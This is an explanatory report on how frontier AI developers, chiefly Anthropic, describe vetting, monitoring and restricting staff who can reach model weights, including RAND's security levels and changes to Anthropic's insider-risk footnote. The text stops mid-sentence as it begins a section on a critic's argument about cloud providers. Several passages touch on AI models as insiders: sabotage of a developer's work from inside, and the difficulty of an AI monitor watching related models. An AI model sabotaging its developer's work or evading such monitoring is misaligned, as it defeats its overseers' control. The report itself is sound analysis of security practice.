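# What frontier AI developers say about vetting staff and insider risk in their safety frameworks

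## What is a personnel security claim, and where do developers make them?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy that names severe harms a model might help cause, such as the making of a biological weapon, and sets out what the company will do as its models get closer to being able to help cause them. Nearly every framework covers theft of the model itself. Because employees could steal the model, some developers also make personnel security claims, which are public statements about how they screen, monitor and restrict their own staff.

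### Weights and the people who can reach them

A thief would want the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND (2024), a US nonprofit research organisation, explained why in *Securing AI Model Weights*. It gave the reported cost of training as $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, models that have long since been superseded. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Someone who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model, and the developer can no longer monitor their requests or block the answers.

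People can have different levels of access to a model's weights. A chatbot customer uses the weights but never sees them, while an engineer debugging the model may have the files open. RAND pointed out that many ordinary workflows, including those that use popular software for debugging and for research into a model's inner workings, give the user the full weights.

Most security controls separate people who have permission from people who do not. Passwords, hardware keys, encryption and firewalls all work this way, and none of them stops an insider, because the insider has permission. The system decrypts the weights for an engineer who plans to steal them just as it does for her colleagues. RAND puts insiders in the same class of attacker as cybercrime syndicates. Insiders have less money and expertise than a syndicate, but they start with access that a syndicate would first have to gain.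 An outsider using an employee's stolen login is hard to distinguish from an insider, so controls on insiders also catch some outsiders.

An honest employee can also become a threat after joining. RAND asked experts how likely a single attempt to recruit or plant someone would be to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. Their scores imply that bribery and extortion would each have a 60 to 80 percent chance of success for attackers at the level of a cybercrime syndicate, and over 80 percent for the most capable states. Criminals would have at most a 20 percent chance of placing a trained candidate in a job, while those states would again have over 80 percent. "Success" here means a useful step towards the weights, which may fall well short of stealing them. These estimates are uncertain because they are rounded expert opinion, answers on this group of attacks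 varied a lot, and only two of the 32 interviewees were insider-threat specialists. The interviewees generally agreed, though, that insiders are a significant source of risk.

A foreign intelligence officer can ask an employee for help without revealing their identity. The officer can pose as a campaigner for openness or for slower AI progress, whichever suits the employee's convictions. This limits what screening can do, because someone with a spotless record could pass every check and still help.

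### Four things a claim can be about

"Personnel security" covers four separate practices, and a company can adopt any of them without the others.

- Screening before access: checks on identity, criminal record or employment history, which a company may repeat later.
- Limits on access: how many people have it, for how long, and whether a second person must approve (multi-party authorization).
- Monitoring during employment: logs of who touched the weights, software that flags unusual behaviour, and people who investigate the flags.
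- Reporting and training: teaching staff to recognise an approach from an outsider, and giving them somewhere to take a worry about a colleague.

Screening and monitoring help only if somebody identifies the person who poses a risk, while limits on access work even against people nobody suspects. Some evidence supports reporting worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, in which people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases. The study doesn't show how often such behaviour is innocent, and it covers only people the authorities caught.

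Public statements often don't distinguish between the four. RAND's recommendations, for example, put background checks, repeat screening, training in how to report a colleague, and warnings about prosecution under one label, "insider threat program". A developer that says it has such a programme may mean it has all of these measures, or only a small team that reads access logs.

### Which documents carry the claims, and how far they bind

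A safety framework is a public promise that the company can rewrite, so a personnel claim in one holds only until the next version. METR, the research nonprofit that introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, listed twelve as of December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve have terms on updating the policy, and all but that of Naver, a South Korean internet company, cover the security of model weights.

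A compliance framework is tied to a law. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The EU Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A sentence about background checks in a compliance framework can therefore have legal consequences that the same sentence in a purely voluntary policy may not. Some companies maintain both kinds of document, so it matters which one a claim comes from.

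Implementation reports and risk reports describe what a company has done, usually for a particular model or period. These descriptions can be false, but they do not commit the company to continuing a practice. Company web pages, such as security overviews, are the least binding. The company can edit or delete them at any time without publishing a list of changes, and they seldom make clear whether a practice covers all staff or only some.

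### One phrase, three rounds of commitments

Much of the wording in these documents comes from a set of voluntary commitments that seven US companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made to the White House in July 2023. One was to invest in cybersecurity and "insider threat safeguards" for unreleased model weights. The White House text lists two personnel measures, restricting weight access to people whose job requires it and running a programme to detect insider threats, but does not include background checks.

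Later that year, the UK government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, including those on securing model weights, ahead of its AI summit at Bletchley Park. Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more had joined by the end of 2025, according to METR. The Seoul text repeats the phrase about insider threat safeguards almost word for word. It also commits the signatories to publish safety frameworks, which is why there are now so many to compare.

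All three were voluntary, and none set a minimum for screening. A company could honour them all without disclosing whom it screens or how.

### RAND's five security levels

By 2024 the first frameworks were out, and RAND observed that they had not yet defined concrete plans for security, even though security was critical to them. Its report tried to supply a shared scale of five levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level has a goal, which is the class of attacker that a system at that level should be able to stop, and a benchmark, which is a list of measures that experts thought would be the minimum for meeting that goal. The table gives the goals and the personnel measures. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it.

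| Level | Goal: the attacker to stop | Personnel measures in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: one person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic security training for new employees |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists: one capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Regular mandatory training for all staff; mock phishing attacks; monitoring software on devices that join the internal network |
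| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates (ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million) and insiders | Background checks on all employees; extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to weights or sensitive systems; training to report suspicious activity; caps on the number of people with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies: 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | A two-tier insider-risk programme; occasional integrity tests; no third-party access to weights; a route for reporting outside the company |
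| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states: 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | Physical protection and counterintelligence support for senior officials and people who handle sensitive material; nobody works with the system alone |

RAND's scale first accounts for insiders at SL3. RAND explicitly excludes them from the SL2 threat model, though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could therefore meet the SL2 benchmark without running a background check on anyone.

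The SL3 benchmark is the most specific on access. It allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits how much data can leave, up to 50 to work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 to make copies. Nobody has standing access; permissions expire unless renewed. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each copy of the full weights, and at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. RAND also wants outside testers to receive employee credentials to find out what a disloyal employee could do. Some of the experts insisted that weights could never be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

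For SL4, RAND recommends that everyone with access to internal systems be covered by an insider threat programme that meets the standard of the US National Insider Threat Policy, which federal agencies follow for classified data. People with direct access to weights would come under a stricter programme, modelled on the Personnel Reliability Program that the US military uses for staff who work with nuclear weapons. This would include some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. RAND recommends the integrity tests mainly because some forms have deterred misconduct, and concedes that their power to predict it is unclear. Staff also need to know whom to tell outside the company, such as the FBI, in case the suspect is one of the company's senior officials.

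RAND warned that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". This is because a company could implement every measure listed for a level and still lose its weights to the attacker named in that level's goal, or keep that attacker out by other means. The experts also agreed less about the higher levels. They largely converged on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3. At the upper end, their views ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would stop anyone to thinking no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. When a developer cites a RAND level, as Google DeepMind does, it matters whether it means the goal or the list of measures, because only the list includes background checks.

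### Vetting for people who know too much

Model weights are too large for an engineer to memorize, which helps defenders. But she can remember an algorithmic insight, meaning a technique or piece of know-how that makes models better or cheaper to train, and pass it on in a short conversation. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended the five levels to this kind of secret. Its insight levels, ISL1 to ISL5, add to the measures for weights.

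Because the secret is in people's heads, the new measures are much stricter on staff. At ISL3 the company screens new hires in relevant roles, carries out random checks, and runs software that learns each user's normal behaviour and flags departures from it. At ISL4 a security team looks for warning signs by combining building-entry logs with information on trips to high-risk places, unusual meetings and the content of communications. Staff with access to the most sensitive insights must disclose any relationship that could expose them to a conflict of interest or to coercion. Staff with access to insights need approval to travel abroad, can work remotely only from approved fixed locations, and may be searched when they leave a secure area. People in privileged roles must take holidays so that a stand-in can notice anything odd.

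Security clearance first appears at ISL5, where the company would restrict certain insights to people within a single country's clearance system (for example, cleared US persons) and would not routinely share them with staff who are foreign nationals. The 2024 benchmark for weights had no close equivalent. Its personnel vetting was strictest at SL4, and SL5 added protection and supervision. A private company cannot grant a clearance by itself, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that the measure might need government involvement. They also list on-site living quarters as a possible requirement.

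They do not claim that any of this would reliably expose a spy. They think an operative planted by a state remains difficult to detect, and they call clearance a more direct but "still imperfect" defence. They put more trust in compartments, which divide the secrets so that no single employee holds the full set. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that strong measures were necessary at the upper levels, and that these would reduce productivity as well as cost a lot of money. The experts disagreed about whether a given company's secrets justified such measures, and the report leaves that decision to the companies.

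## What has Anthropic said about staff who can reach its weights?

Anthropic has described in some detail how an employee gets access to model weights, but it has published much less about how it decides which employees to trust with them. Its security standards, plans and implementation report from 2023 to 2025 covered limits on access, monitoring and the reporting of risks, but none of them listed background checks. Anthropic may still run such checks, because it presented most of these lists as summaries.

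Several of the measures Anthropic listed began as conditions for training a more dangerous model and became non-binding plans a year later. Some of those then appeared in a report on what the company had done.

### July 2023: a second person for every request

Four days after the White House commitments of July 2023, Anthropic published a blog post, *Frontier Model Security* (2023), recommending "two-party control", its name for multi-party authorization, for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model. Nobody would have standing access to the critical systems. An engineer who needed access would ask a coworker, give a business reason, and receive it for a limited time. Anthropic compared this to a vault that takes two people with two keys to open, and pointed out that large technology companies already used the method, partly to defend against insiders.

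Two-party control makes theft harder for an insider because she has to deceive or recruit a colleague. It is weaker against someone whose job gives her a real reason to open the weights, because she can make a truthful request, have a colleague approve it in good faith, and then misuse the access. The protection a colleague adds depends on whether he knows enough about her work to doubt her stated reason, and on how many such requests he approves in a week.

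The post was mainly advice to the industry and to governments. Anthropic argued that even small AI companies could afford two-party control, and that governments could require it of AI firms that sell to them. About itself, Anthropic said only that it "is implementing" the measure, and didn't give a completion date or list the systems covered. The post makes no recommendation about vetting the people who make or approve the requests.

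### September 2023: insiders in the first policy

Anthropic's (2023) Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0, took effect on 19 September. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and set security measures for each. ASL-2 covered models that were current at the time, such as Claude 2. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without human help.

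For ASL-2, Anthropic committed to limiting weight access to people whose job required it and establishing a "robust insider threat detection program". Both measures came from the White House commitments, which the policy cites. An appendix added regular security training for all employees and an insider-risk programme that would "tie access to job roles".

The ASL-3 measures went further. Those that concern staff were:

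- insider threat programmes "hardened to require multi-party controls", with incentives for staff to report risks;
- access to weights through managed interfaces, so that people could work with a model without downloading it;
- notice to employees that the company monitors what they do with the weights;
- an internal red team (staff whose job is to attack the company's own systems) that would test for insider threats;
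- need-to-know limits on training techniques and hyperparameters, the settings chosen for a training run.

The last of these protects the knowledge that RAND later called algorithmic insights. Anthropic had begun classifying its proprietary data by then, but splitting up access to its code was still "a goal prior to ASL-3".

Version 1.0 also addressed employees who misuse a model without stealing it. It listed misuse by "compromised or malicious" internal users as a risk. Once a model reached ASL-3, the company would log everything staff typed into it and everything it produced, keep the logs for at least 30 days, and monitor them for harmful use. This matters because an employee without access to a model's weights may still be able to use it without the safeguards that customers face.

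As written, these commitments were strong. Anthropic promised to have the ASL-3 security measures in place before training an ASL-3 model, and to pause training if it could not comply. The lack of an approval system for weight access could therefore have been a reason to stop a training run.

The wording made such a failure hard to establish, though. The company committed to "security themes" and wrote most of the measures with "should". It did not say how many people might have access or what would count as a hardened programme. It consulted the RAND authors while they were still preparing their report, and several of its measures resemble RAND's later SL3 benchmark. Anthropic's two lists contain nothing equivalent to the benchmark's background checks or repeat screening. Anthropic called the lists previews and promised that, after RAND published its report, it would release fuller lists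 of the measures it had implemented.

### October 2024: an outcome in place of a list

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024, after RAND's report came out, and removed most of the ASL-3 measures just listed. According to the changelog in version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company wanted "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" requirements so that it could adapt its safeguards as it learned more.

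Anthropic's standard was to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The company counted its own employees among those attackers. In a footnote, it promised "robust insider risk controls to mitigate most insider risk", but excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. To show that it had met the standard, Anthropic would have to map the threats, adopt suitable security frameworks and plan audits. It expected the controls to include "weight access minimization and monitoring", but did not commit to requiring a second person's approval, rewarding people for reporting risks, or telling employees that it monitors them.

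There is a reasonable case for this change, because a company that promises specific controls years ahead may spend money on the wrong ones. An outcome also at least identifies whom the defence has to stop, and version 2.0 did this more exactly than version 1.0 by naming the groups of attackers in scope and out of scope. But an outsider can expect a yes or no when asking whether an approval system exists, whereas deciding whether a company is "highly protected" against its own staff takes judgement. Anthropic gave that decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy.

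In the new standard, Anthropic committed to align "where appropriate" with existing guidance on securing weights, and named RAND's 2024 report as an example. That report recommends background checks, but Anthropic could decide under this qualifier that they were not appropriate.

Anthropic kept most of the ASL-2 wording on staff almost unchanged under the heading "Workforce", including the regular training and the insider-risk programme that ties access to job roles. The ASL-2 standard therefore described an insider programme more concretely than the ASL-3 standard, which covers more dangerous models. Neither standard included the need-to-know limit on training techniques that had been an ASL-3 commitment in version 1.0.

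In version 2.1, Anthropic also promised to share summaries of its safety reports with "regular-clearance staff", and a less redacted version with a smaller group. The term "regular-clearance" implies that some employees have a higher clearance than others. It looks like an internal grade that determines who may read what, not a government security clearance. The policy does not define the grades or describe what an employee must do to move up, so a higher grade might require a fresh background check or only a manager's approval.

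### The list of plans

On the same day, Anthropic published a separate list of planned ASL-3 safeguards that included much of what the new standard left out. Anthropic (2026) keeps the list on its web page of updates to the policy and describes the plans there as "non-binding descriptions". It said many of the security measures were already in place but did not identify which.

Anthropic planned "multiple clearance levels", with permissions set for each role. These permissions would cover training techniques and hyperparameters as well as weights, so the need-to-know rule from version 1.0 remained as a plan. Compartments would limit how much any one attacker or insider could reach. Researchers would get tools for working without direct access to the weights.

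Anthropic planned to remove "persistent, high-privilege access" to its weights. Anyone who needed access would confirm the request on a hardware device, write a justification and get another employee's approval. The permission would be temporary and as narrow as the task allowed. This was a more detailed version of the July 2023 arrangement. Anthropic's plan for mandatory review of production code was new, and it matters because an engineer who can change the access system's code unsupervised may be able to grant herself access.

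Anthropic would combine manual checks of who had opened the weights with automated alerts. It would also plant honeypots, including fake model weights, which nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. Honeypots are one of the few controls that can expose an insider who has not yet taken anything of value. But an employee who knows where the real weights are can avoid them, so honeypots probably work better against outsiders and staff exploring parts of the system they don't normally use.

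The company also planned to teach employees about insider risk and to "establish a structured insider threat program to incentivize risk reporting". Outside testers would simulate an insider attack, and the in-house security team would include experts in insider risk.

The list covers three of the four personnel practices (limits on access, monitoring, and reporting and training) but not the screening of employees. It does include vetting of other parties. Anthropic described a due-diligence process to judge the "overall trustworthiness" of outside partners who wanted a model with reduced safeguards, and it planned to buy employees' computers directly from vetted manufacturers.

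### May 2025: what Anthropic reported was in place

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed the extra protection, but could no longer rule out the need. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures, and the most developed personnel measure in it is two-party control. Any employee requesting access to the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second party's authorization. The permission then expires automatically.

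This is close to what Anthropic had recommended 22 months earlier, and a footnote refers back to the 2023 post. It is unclear when the system came into use. The company lists it among the enhancements made for ASL-3 but elsewhere in the report mentions its "continued use", which suggests that some form of it was already running. Anthropic does not say in the report how many people can request access, what share of requests colleagues refuse, or whether the second party has to come from another team.

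A newer measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model's full weights are a very large file, so a low enough limit would make copying them slow and conspicuous. This could stop an insider whose access request had been honest and properly approved, which two-party control cannot do. Anthropic called its version preliminary and expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult.

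The next table compares the four texts on each personnel measure. "Not mentioned" means only that Anthropic did not include the measure in that text.

| Measure | Version 1.0, security commitments (2023) | ASL-3 standard in version 2.1 (2025) | List of plans (October 2024) | ASL-3 report (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second person's approval for weight access | Committed for ASL-3 | Not mentioned | Planned | In place |
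| Temporary access only | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Planned | In place |
| Work on weights through tools, without direct access | Committed for ASL-3 | "Weight access minimization" expected | Planned | Not mentioned |
| Limits on who sees training techniques | Committed for ASL-3 | Not mentioned | Planned | Outside the report's focus on weights |
| Monitoring of weight access | Committed for ASL-3, with notice to staff | Expected | Planned | In place; notice to staff not mentioned |
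| Incentives for staff to report risks | Committed for ASL-3 | Not mentioned | Planned, through an insider threat programme | Not mentioned |
| Tests that simulate an insider | Committed for ASL-3 | Independent testing, type of attack left open | Planned | Simulated attacks; insider scenarios not specified |
| Background checks or other screening | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

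Most of the measures that Anthropic reported as complete are technical and enforced by software. The report does not list the organisational measures that Anthropic had planned in October 2024, such as clearance levels, education on insider risk and a structured insider threat programme. These may well have existed, since Anthropic counted more than 100 new controls and explained that it was describing only some of them. But Anthropic does not say in the report whether anybody at the company investigates a worrying pattern of behaviour by a colleague.

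In the document, Anthropic applied the word "vetted" to hardware vendors and to customers who receive exemptions from certain safeguards, but not to employees. It also required outside partners that run its models to have security controls equivalent to its own, including "insider threat protections", but did not say what those protections are.

Anthropic listed "coercing employees to assist in attacks" among physical attacks, alongside break-ins at its offices. Screening people when hiring them would do little to prevent coercion. Two-party control helps if the attacker is coercing only one person. The report does not mention a confidential way for an employee under pressure to ask for help, which would address coercion directly.

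Anthropic reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles, only just within the 5 to 10 percent it had expected the standard to require. Its remaining tasks included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Some employees or systems were therefore exempt from some controls, and Anthropic did not say in the report whether two-party control was one of them. The company also reserved the right to switch off ASL-3 measures if it found a model did not need them.

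The standard had become narrower by then. Earlier versions had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded all "sophisticated" insiders.

### From December 2025: a legal document and a set of goals

In December 2025, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework because of California's SB 53. According to its announcement, the framework covers how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. The announcement does not discuss measures for staff. Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy, a separate document, as its voluntary account of best practice, which may go beyond the law or differ from it. From then on, a personnel measure could be in either document or both.

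Two months later, on 24 February, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the voluntary policy, a rewrite. It explained that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards it had envisaged for more capable models. It gave the example of RAND's SL5, which RAND considered unattainable without help from national security agencies. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

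That reasoning applies quite well to the strictest personnel measures, such as security clearances and counterintelligence support, but not to ordinary background checks. RAND placed those checks at SL3, two levels lower, and an employer can commission them without government help.

Version 3.0 came with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published set of targets for security and other safety work. Anthropic described these as public goals rather than "hard commitments", and said it would openly grade its progress on them. One target is for the company to keep central records of all its critical AI development activities and have AI analyse them for "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)", among other problems.

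This would expand monitoring considerably. The controls Anthropic reported in 2025 focused on access to weights and other critical assets. Records of all critical development work would also cover employees who never open the weights but could sabotage a training run or leak a technique. They could also reveal patterns that don't appear in any single access log. But Anthropic did not describe who would see the results, what would count as concerning, or what would happen to an employee flagged by mistake.

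The goal also widens the meaning of "insider" to include the company's own models. By 2026 those models could write and run code and carry out long tasks without supervision, so a model working inside Anthropic might have access similar to an engineer's. On the same page as its policy updates, Anthropic had committed to write reports on the risk of sabotage by each new frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5. Using AI to look for insiders is therefore a problem, because the system doing the analysis could be closely related to one of the models under suspicion. Anthropic does not discuss in the announcement how it would guard against that.

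On 2 April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two of its roadmap goals, launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. The analysis of insider behaviour was not one of them. Anthropic also revised the policy three times that spring (versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3). Its revision notes describe changes to capability thresholds, outside review and terminology, but none to the treatment of staff.

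The rewritten policy also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic said it would publish every three to six months. They are to explain the safeguards in use and any gap between the company's security and what it recommends for the industry, which could include a shortfall in personnel security. Anthropic may redact the public version for reasons that include public safety, privacy and intellectual property, and each of these could plausibly justify removing details of how it monitors employees.

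### Reporting a colleague and reporting the company

Anthropic has said more about how staff can report the company than about how they can report each other. In version 1.0 of its policy, it promised a process for staff to report anonymously that the company was breaking the policy. From version 2.0 onwards, it also promised protection from retaliation and a route to members of the board for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. In an update it gave staff in February 2026 and published in March, it added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

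These channels could catch some insiders. An employee who saw a colleague bypass the approval system could report it as a breach of policy. But most early signs of an insider threat, such as unexplained trips or an unusual interest in someone else's project, break no safety policy. The October 2024 plan for an insider threat programme was better suited to catching those signs, since its stated purpose was to encourage staff to report risks. The board route covers complaints about one named official and stays inside Anthropic, whereas RAND's SL4 calls for an outside route as well.

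Anthropic (2026) lists three reporting channels on its Transparency Hub, a web page on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, last updated on 23 July 2026. They are an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety concerns, and the anonymous channel for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The page does not describe any of them as a place to raise concerns about a colleague.

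On the same page, Anthropic says that its models have two-party controls, that it checks each user's permission individually, and that users must prove their identity in more than one way. This statement appears in a passage about security during external testing and does not distinguish access to the weights from other kinds of access. As a description on a web page, it binds Anthropic less than the 2023 policy did, but it is more definite than the July 2023 post, in which the company was still implementing two-party controls. The page sets security requirements for suppliers that handle Anthropic's data, including independent audits, but no screening requirement for Anthropic's own staff.

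| Document | Date | Words on personnel | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Model Security* | 25 July 2023 | No "persistent access"; a coworker grants "time-limited access" | Recommendation to the industry; Anthropic "is implementing" it |
| Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0, ASL-2 | 19 September 2023 | "robust insider threat detection program" | Commitment |
| Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0, ASL-3 | 19 September 2023 | Insider threat programmes "hardened to require multi-party controls" | Commitment, due before training an ASL-3 model |
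| Responsible Scaling Policy 2.0 and 2.1 | 15 October 2024; 31 March 2025 | "robust insider risk controls to mitigate most insider risk" | Commitment to an outcome |
| List of planned ASL-3 safeguards | 15 October 2024 | "multiple clearance levels"; "structured insider threat program" | Plan, labelled non-binding |
| Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | "robust controls to mitigate basic insider risk" | Commitment to a narrower outcome |
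| ASL-3 report | May 2025 | "authorization from a second party at the time of the request" | Description |
| Announcement of the Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | Protection of weights in general; no measure for staff | Description of a legal compliance document |
| Announcement of version 3.0 and the Frontier Safety Roadmap | 24 February 2026 | AI analysis of records for "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)" | Public goal, not a "hard commitment" |
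| Update notes for versions 3.1 to 3.3 | 2 April to 26 May 2026 | No change to personnel measures noted | Description of revisions |
| Transparency Hub | 23 July 2026 | "two-party controls, with explicit per-user access validation" | Description |

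## Why did Anthropic exclude "sophisticated insiders" in May 2025?

Until May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard required protection against nearly all disloyal employees. That month the company amended a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy to exclude those best placed to steal the model weights. Anthropic said theft by these few people would add little to the dangers the standard addresses. The change came eight days before the company first applied the standard, and critics questioned both the reasoning and the timing.

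### One footnote, two wordings

The ASL-3 Security Standard lists the attackers that Anthropic must be "highly protected" against. The list is the same in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). It covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, state programmes that use untargeted techniques, and "internal employees", the term to which the footnote is attached.

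| | Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | "robust insider risk controls to mitigate most insider risk" | "robust controls to mitigate basic insider risk" |
| Out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Basic insider | No definition | Someone who "does not have persistent or time-limited access" to systems that process weights |
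| Sophisticated insider | No definition | Someone who has standing access to those systems or "can request time-limited access" |

The footnote in version 2.1 excluded only people who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. In version 2.2, either condition is enough. This changes less than it seems for insiders working for states, because the main text of both versions already excluded state programmes that target Anthropic through "insider compromise". The larger change is for highly sophisticated employees who steal for themselves, a criminal group or a competitor, whom only version 2.2 excludes.

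Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill. Even an unskilled engineer counts as one if they have standing access, and a skilled hacker in the finance department who cannot request access is a basic insider.

### A recruiter, a researcher and an engineer

Suppose three employees each decide, alone, to steal and sell the model weights. The first is a recruiter who has no access and can't request it. The second is a researcher who can request temporary access, and the third is an infrastructure engineer with standing access.

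| Employee | Version 2.1, acting alone | Version 2.2, acting alone | Version 2.2, working for a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | In scope | In scope | Probably out |
| Researcher | In scope | Out, on the likeliest reading | Out |
| Engineer | In scope | Out | Out |

The researcher's case is less certain because the two definitions overlap. On a day when she has no open permission, she lacks access and so fits the definition of a basic insider. But she can request access, so she also fits the definition of a sophisticated one. Anthropic almost certainly meant to exclude her, since otherwise the words about requesting access would add very little to the definition. The case of the recruiter who works for a state is similarly unclear, because his access makes him a basic insider, whom Anthropic promises to guard against, but he is also state-compromised. Under Anthropic's policy, the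 Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive decides what an unintentionally ambiguous passage means, and the company aims to clarify it in the next update.

How many people the exclusion covers depends on how many employees can request access and on what "systems that process model weights" means, and Anthropic specified neither. Its plan to replace standing access with temporary permissions doesn't reduce the number who can request access, because an engineer who loses standing access but can still request temporary access remains "sophisticated". Anthropic can't have meant "systems that process model weights" to include every employee's chats with Claude, although the loosest reading would, since such a system produces every answer. But it is unclear whether the phrase covers a researcher who runs experiments through an internal tool that never shows her the weights.

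The exclusion matters for vetting because screening is most valuable for people who can access the weights. Even if Anthropic's "robust controls" against basic insiders included background checks, that commitment would cover staff such as recruiters, not the engineers who can access the weights.

### A threat can be out of scope and still face controls

Once Anthropic puts a threat out of scope, it no longer has to show that it can stop it. The policy requires the company to report on how it meets the standard, and to restrict deployment and further scaling if it cannot make the case. A serious weakness in its defences against its own engineers could in principle have led to those restrictions before 14 May, but not afterwards.

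Anthropic still defended against these people to some extent. The two-party control it described later that month applies directly to the researcher, and limits on outgoing data would slow the engineer too. In the amended footnote, Anthropic also committed to keep strengthening its insider protections as it prepared for higher security levels.

Some of these controls are still necessary because a cybercrime group, which remains in scope, could take over the engineer's account. But a control that stops account thieves, such as a hardware key, may do nothing to stop the engineer herself. The amended standard covered cybercrime groups but only the insiders with the least access, whereas RAND's SL3 is meant to stop both cybercrime groups and insiders.

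### Anthropic's reasons

The ASL-3 Security Standard applied at two capability thresholds. In the changelog at the end of version 2.2, Anthropic argued that neither threshold required protection against sophisticated or state-compromised insiders.

At the first threshold, a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic was concerned that large numbers of people would use such a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, which gets past a model's safeguards across many different requests, was more likely to lead to this than theft was. The "relatively small number" of employees who might be able to steal the model therefore did not significantly affect the risk.

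At the second threshold, a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company worried mainly about AI systems at this threshold sabotaging its work from inside, which generally doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

The first argument is reasonable if the thief keeps the weights or uses them with a few accomplices. It is weaker if the thief publishes them, because one engineer could give an unguarded model to everyone. Anthropic counted the people who might steal the model, but the danger it described depends on how many people end up using it. A theft is also harder to undo than a jailbreak. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak, and its policy requires it to do so quickly, but it cannot recall weights that strangers have copied.

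The amendment also fits awkwardly with the rest of the policy. Anthropic still required protection against theft at the weapons threshold, on the grounds that the capability "could greatly increase the number of actors" able to cause such damage. It summarised the standard as protection against "non-state attackers", a group that includes an engineer who steals for her own profit.

The second argument leaves out what a thief could do with a model that automates research. A competitor or a hostile government could use it to speed up its own AI development, possibly with fewer precautions. ASL-3 security also has to be sufficient for every model between the ASL-3 threshold and the next one. For AI research, Anthropic set the next threshold at a dramatic acceleration, roughly two years of average progress in one year. A model just short of that would be well worth stealing, and Anthropic's point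 about sabotage gives no reason to think an insider wouldn't try. The exclusion was therefore easier to defend for the models of May 2025 than for the more capable models the standard might later have to cover.

### Eight days before the standard took effect

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections on 22 May. The obvious suspicion is that Anthropic lowered its standard on insiders after finding it could not meet it.

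Anthropic could instead have met the old standard for a while by means too burdensome to keep up. The policy allowed interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on a single-purpose, isolated network. Anthropic might also have met the old standard in full and decided that the effort was better used elsewhere. It has not published an assessment of its security against the version 2.1 wording, so the timing gives grounds for suspicion but doesn't show a breach.

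Some critics also accused Anthropic of hiding the change. A summary of *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats the charge that the company weakened its insider protections "without forthright public acknowledgment". That is unfair about disclosure, since Anthropic published the new text, a marked-up comparison with the old one, and its reasons. It is fairer as a criticism of how Anthropic described the change. On its updates page, Anthropic calls version 2.2 "a minor revision, amending a footnote". The revision was short, but it removed the engineer and very probably the researcher from the standard.

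### Habryka's argument about cloud providers

The new definitions led to a dispute six months later about people who don't work for Anthropic at all. Anthropic runs Claude in data centres that belong to other companies, whose staff can reach the machines. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that this probably put Anthropic in breach of its policy. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned as follows:

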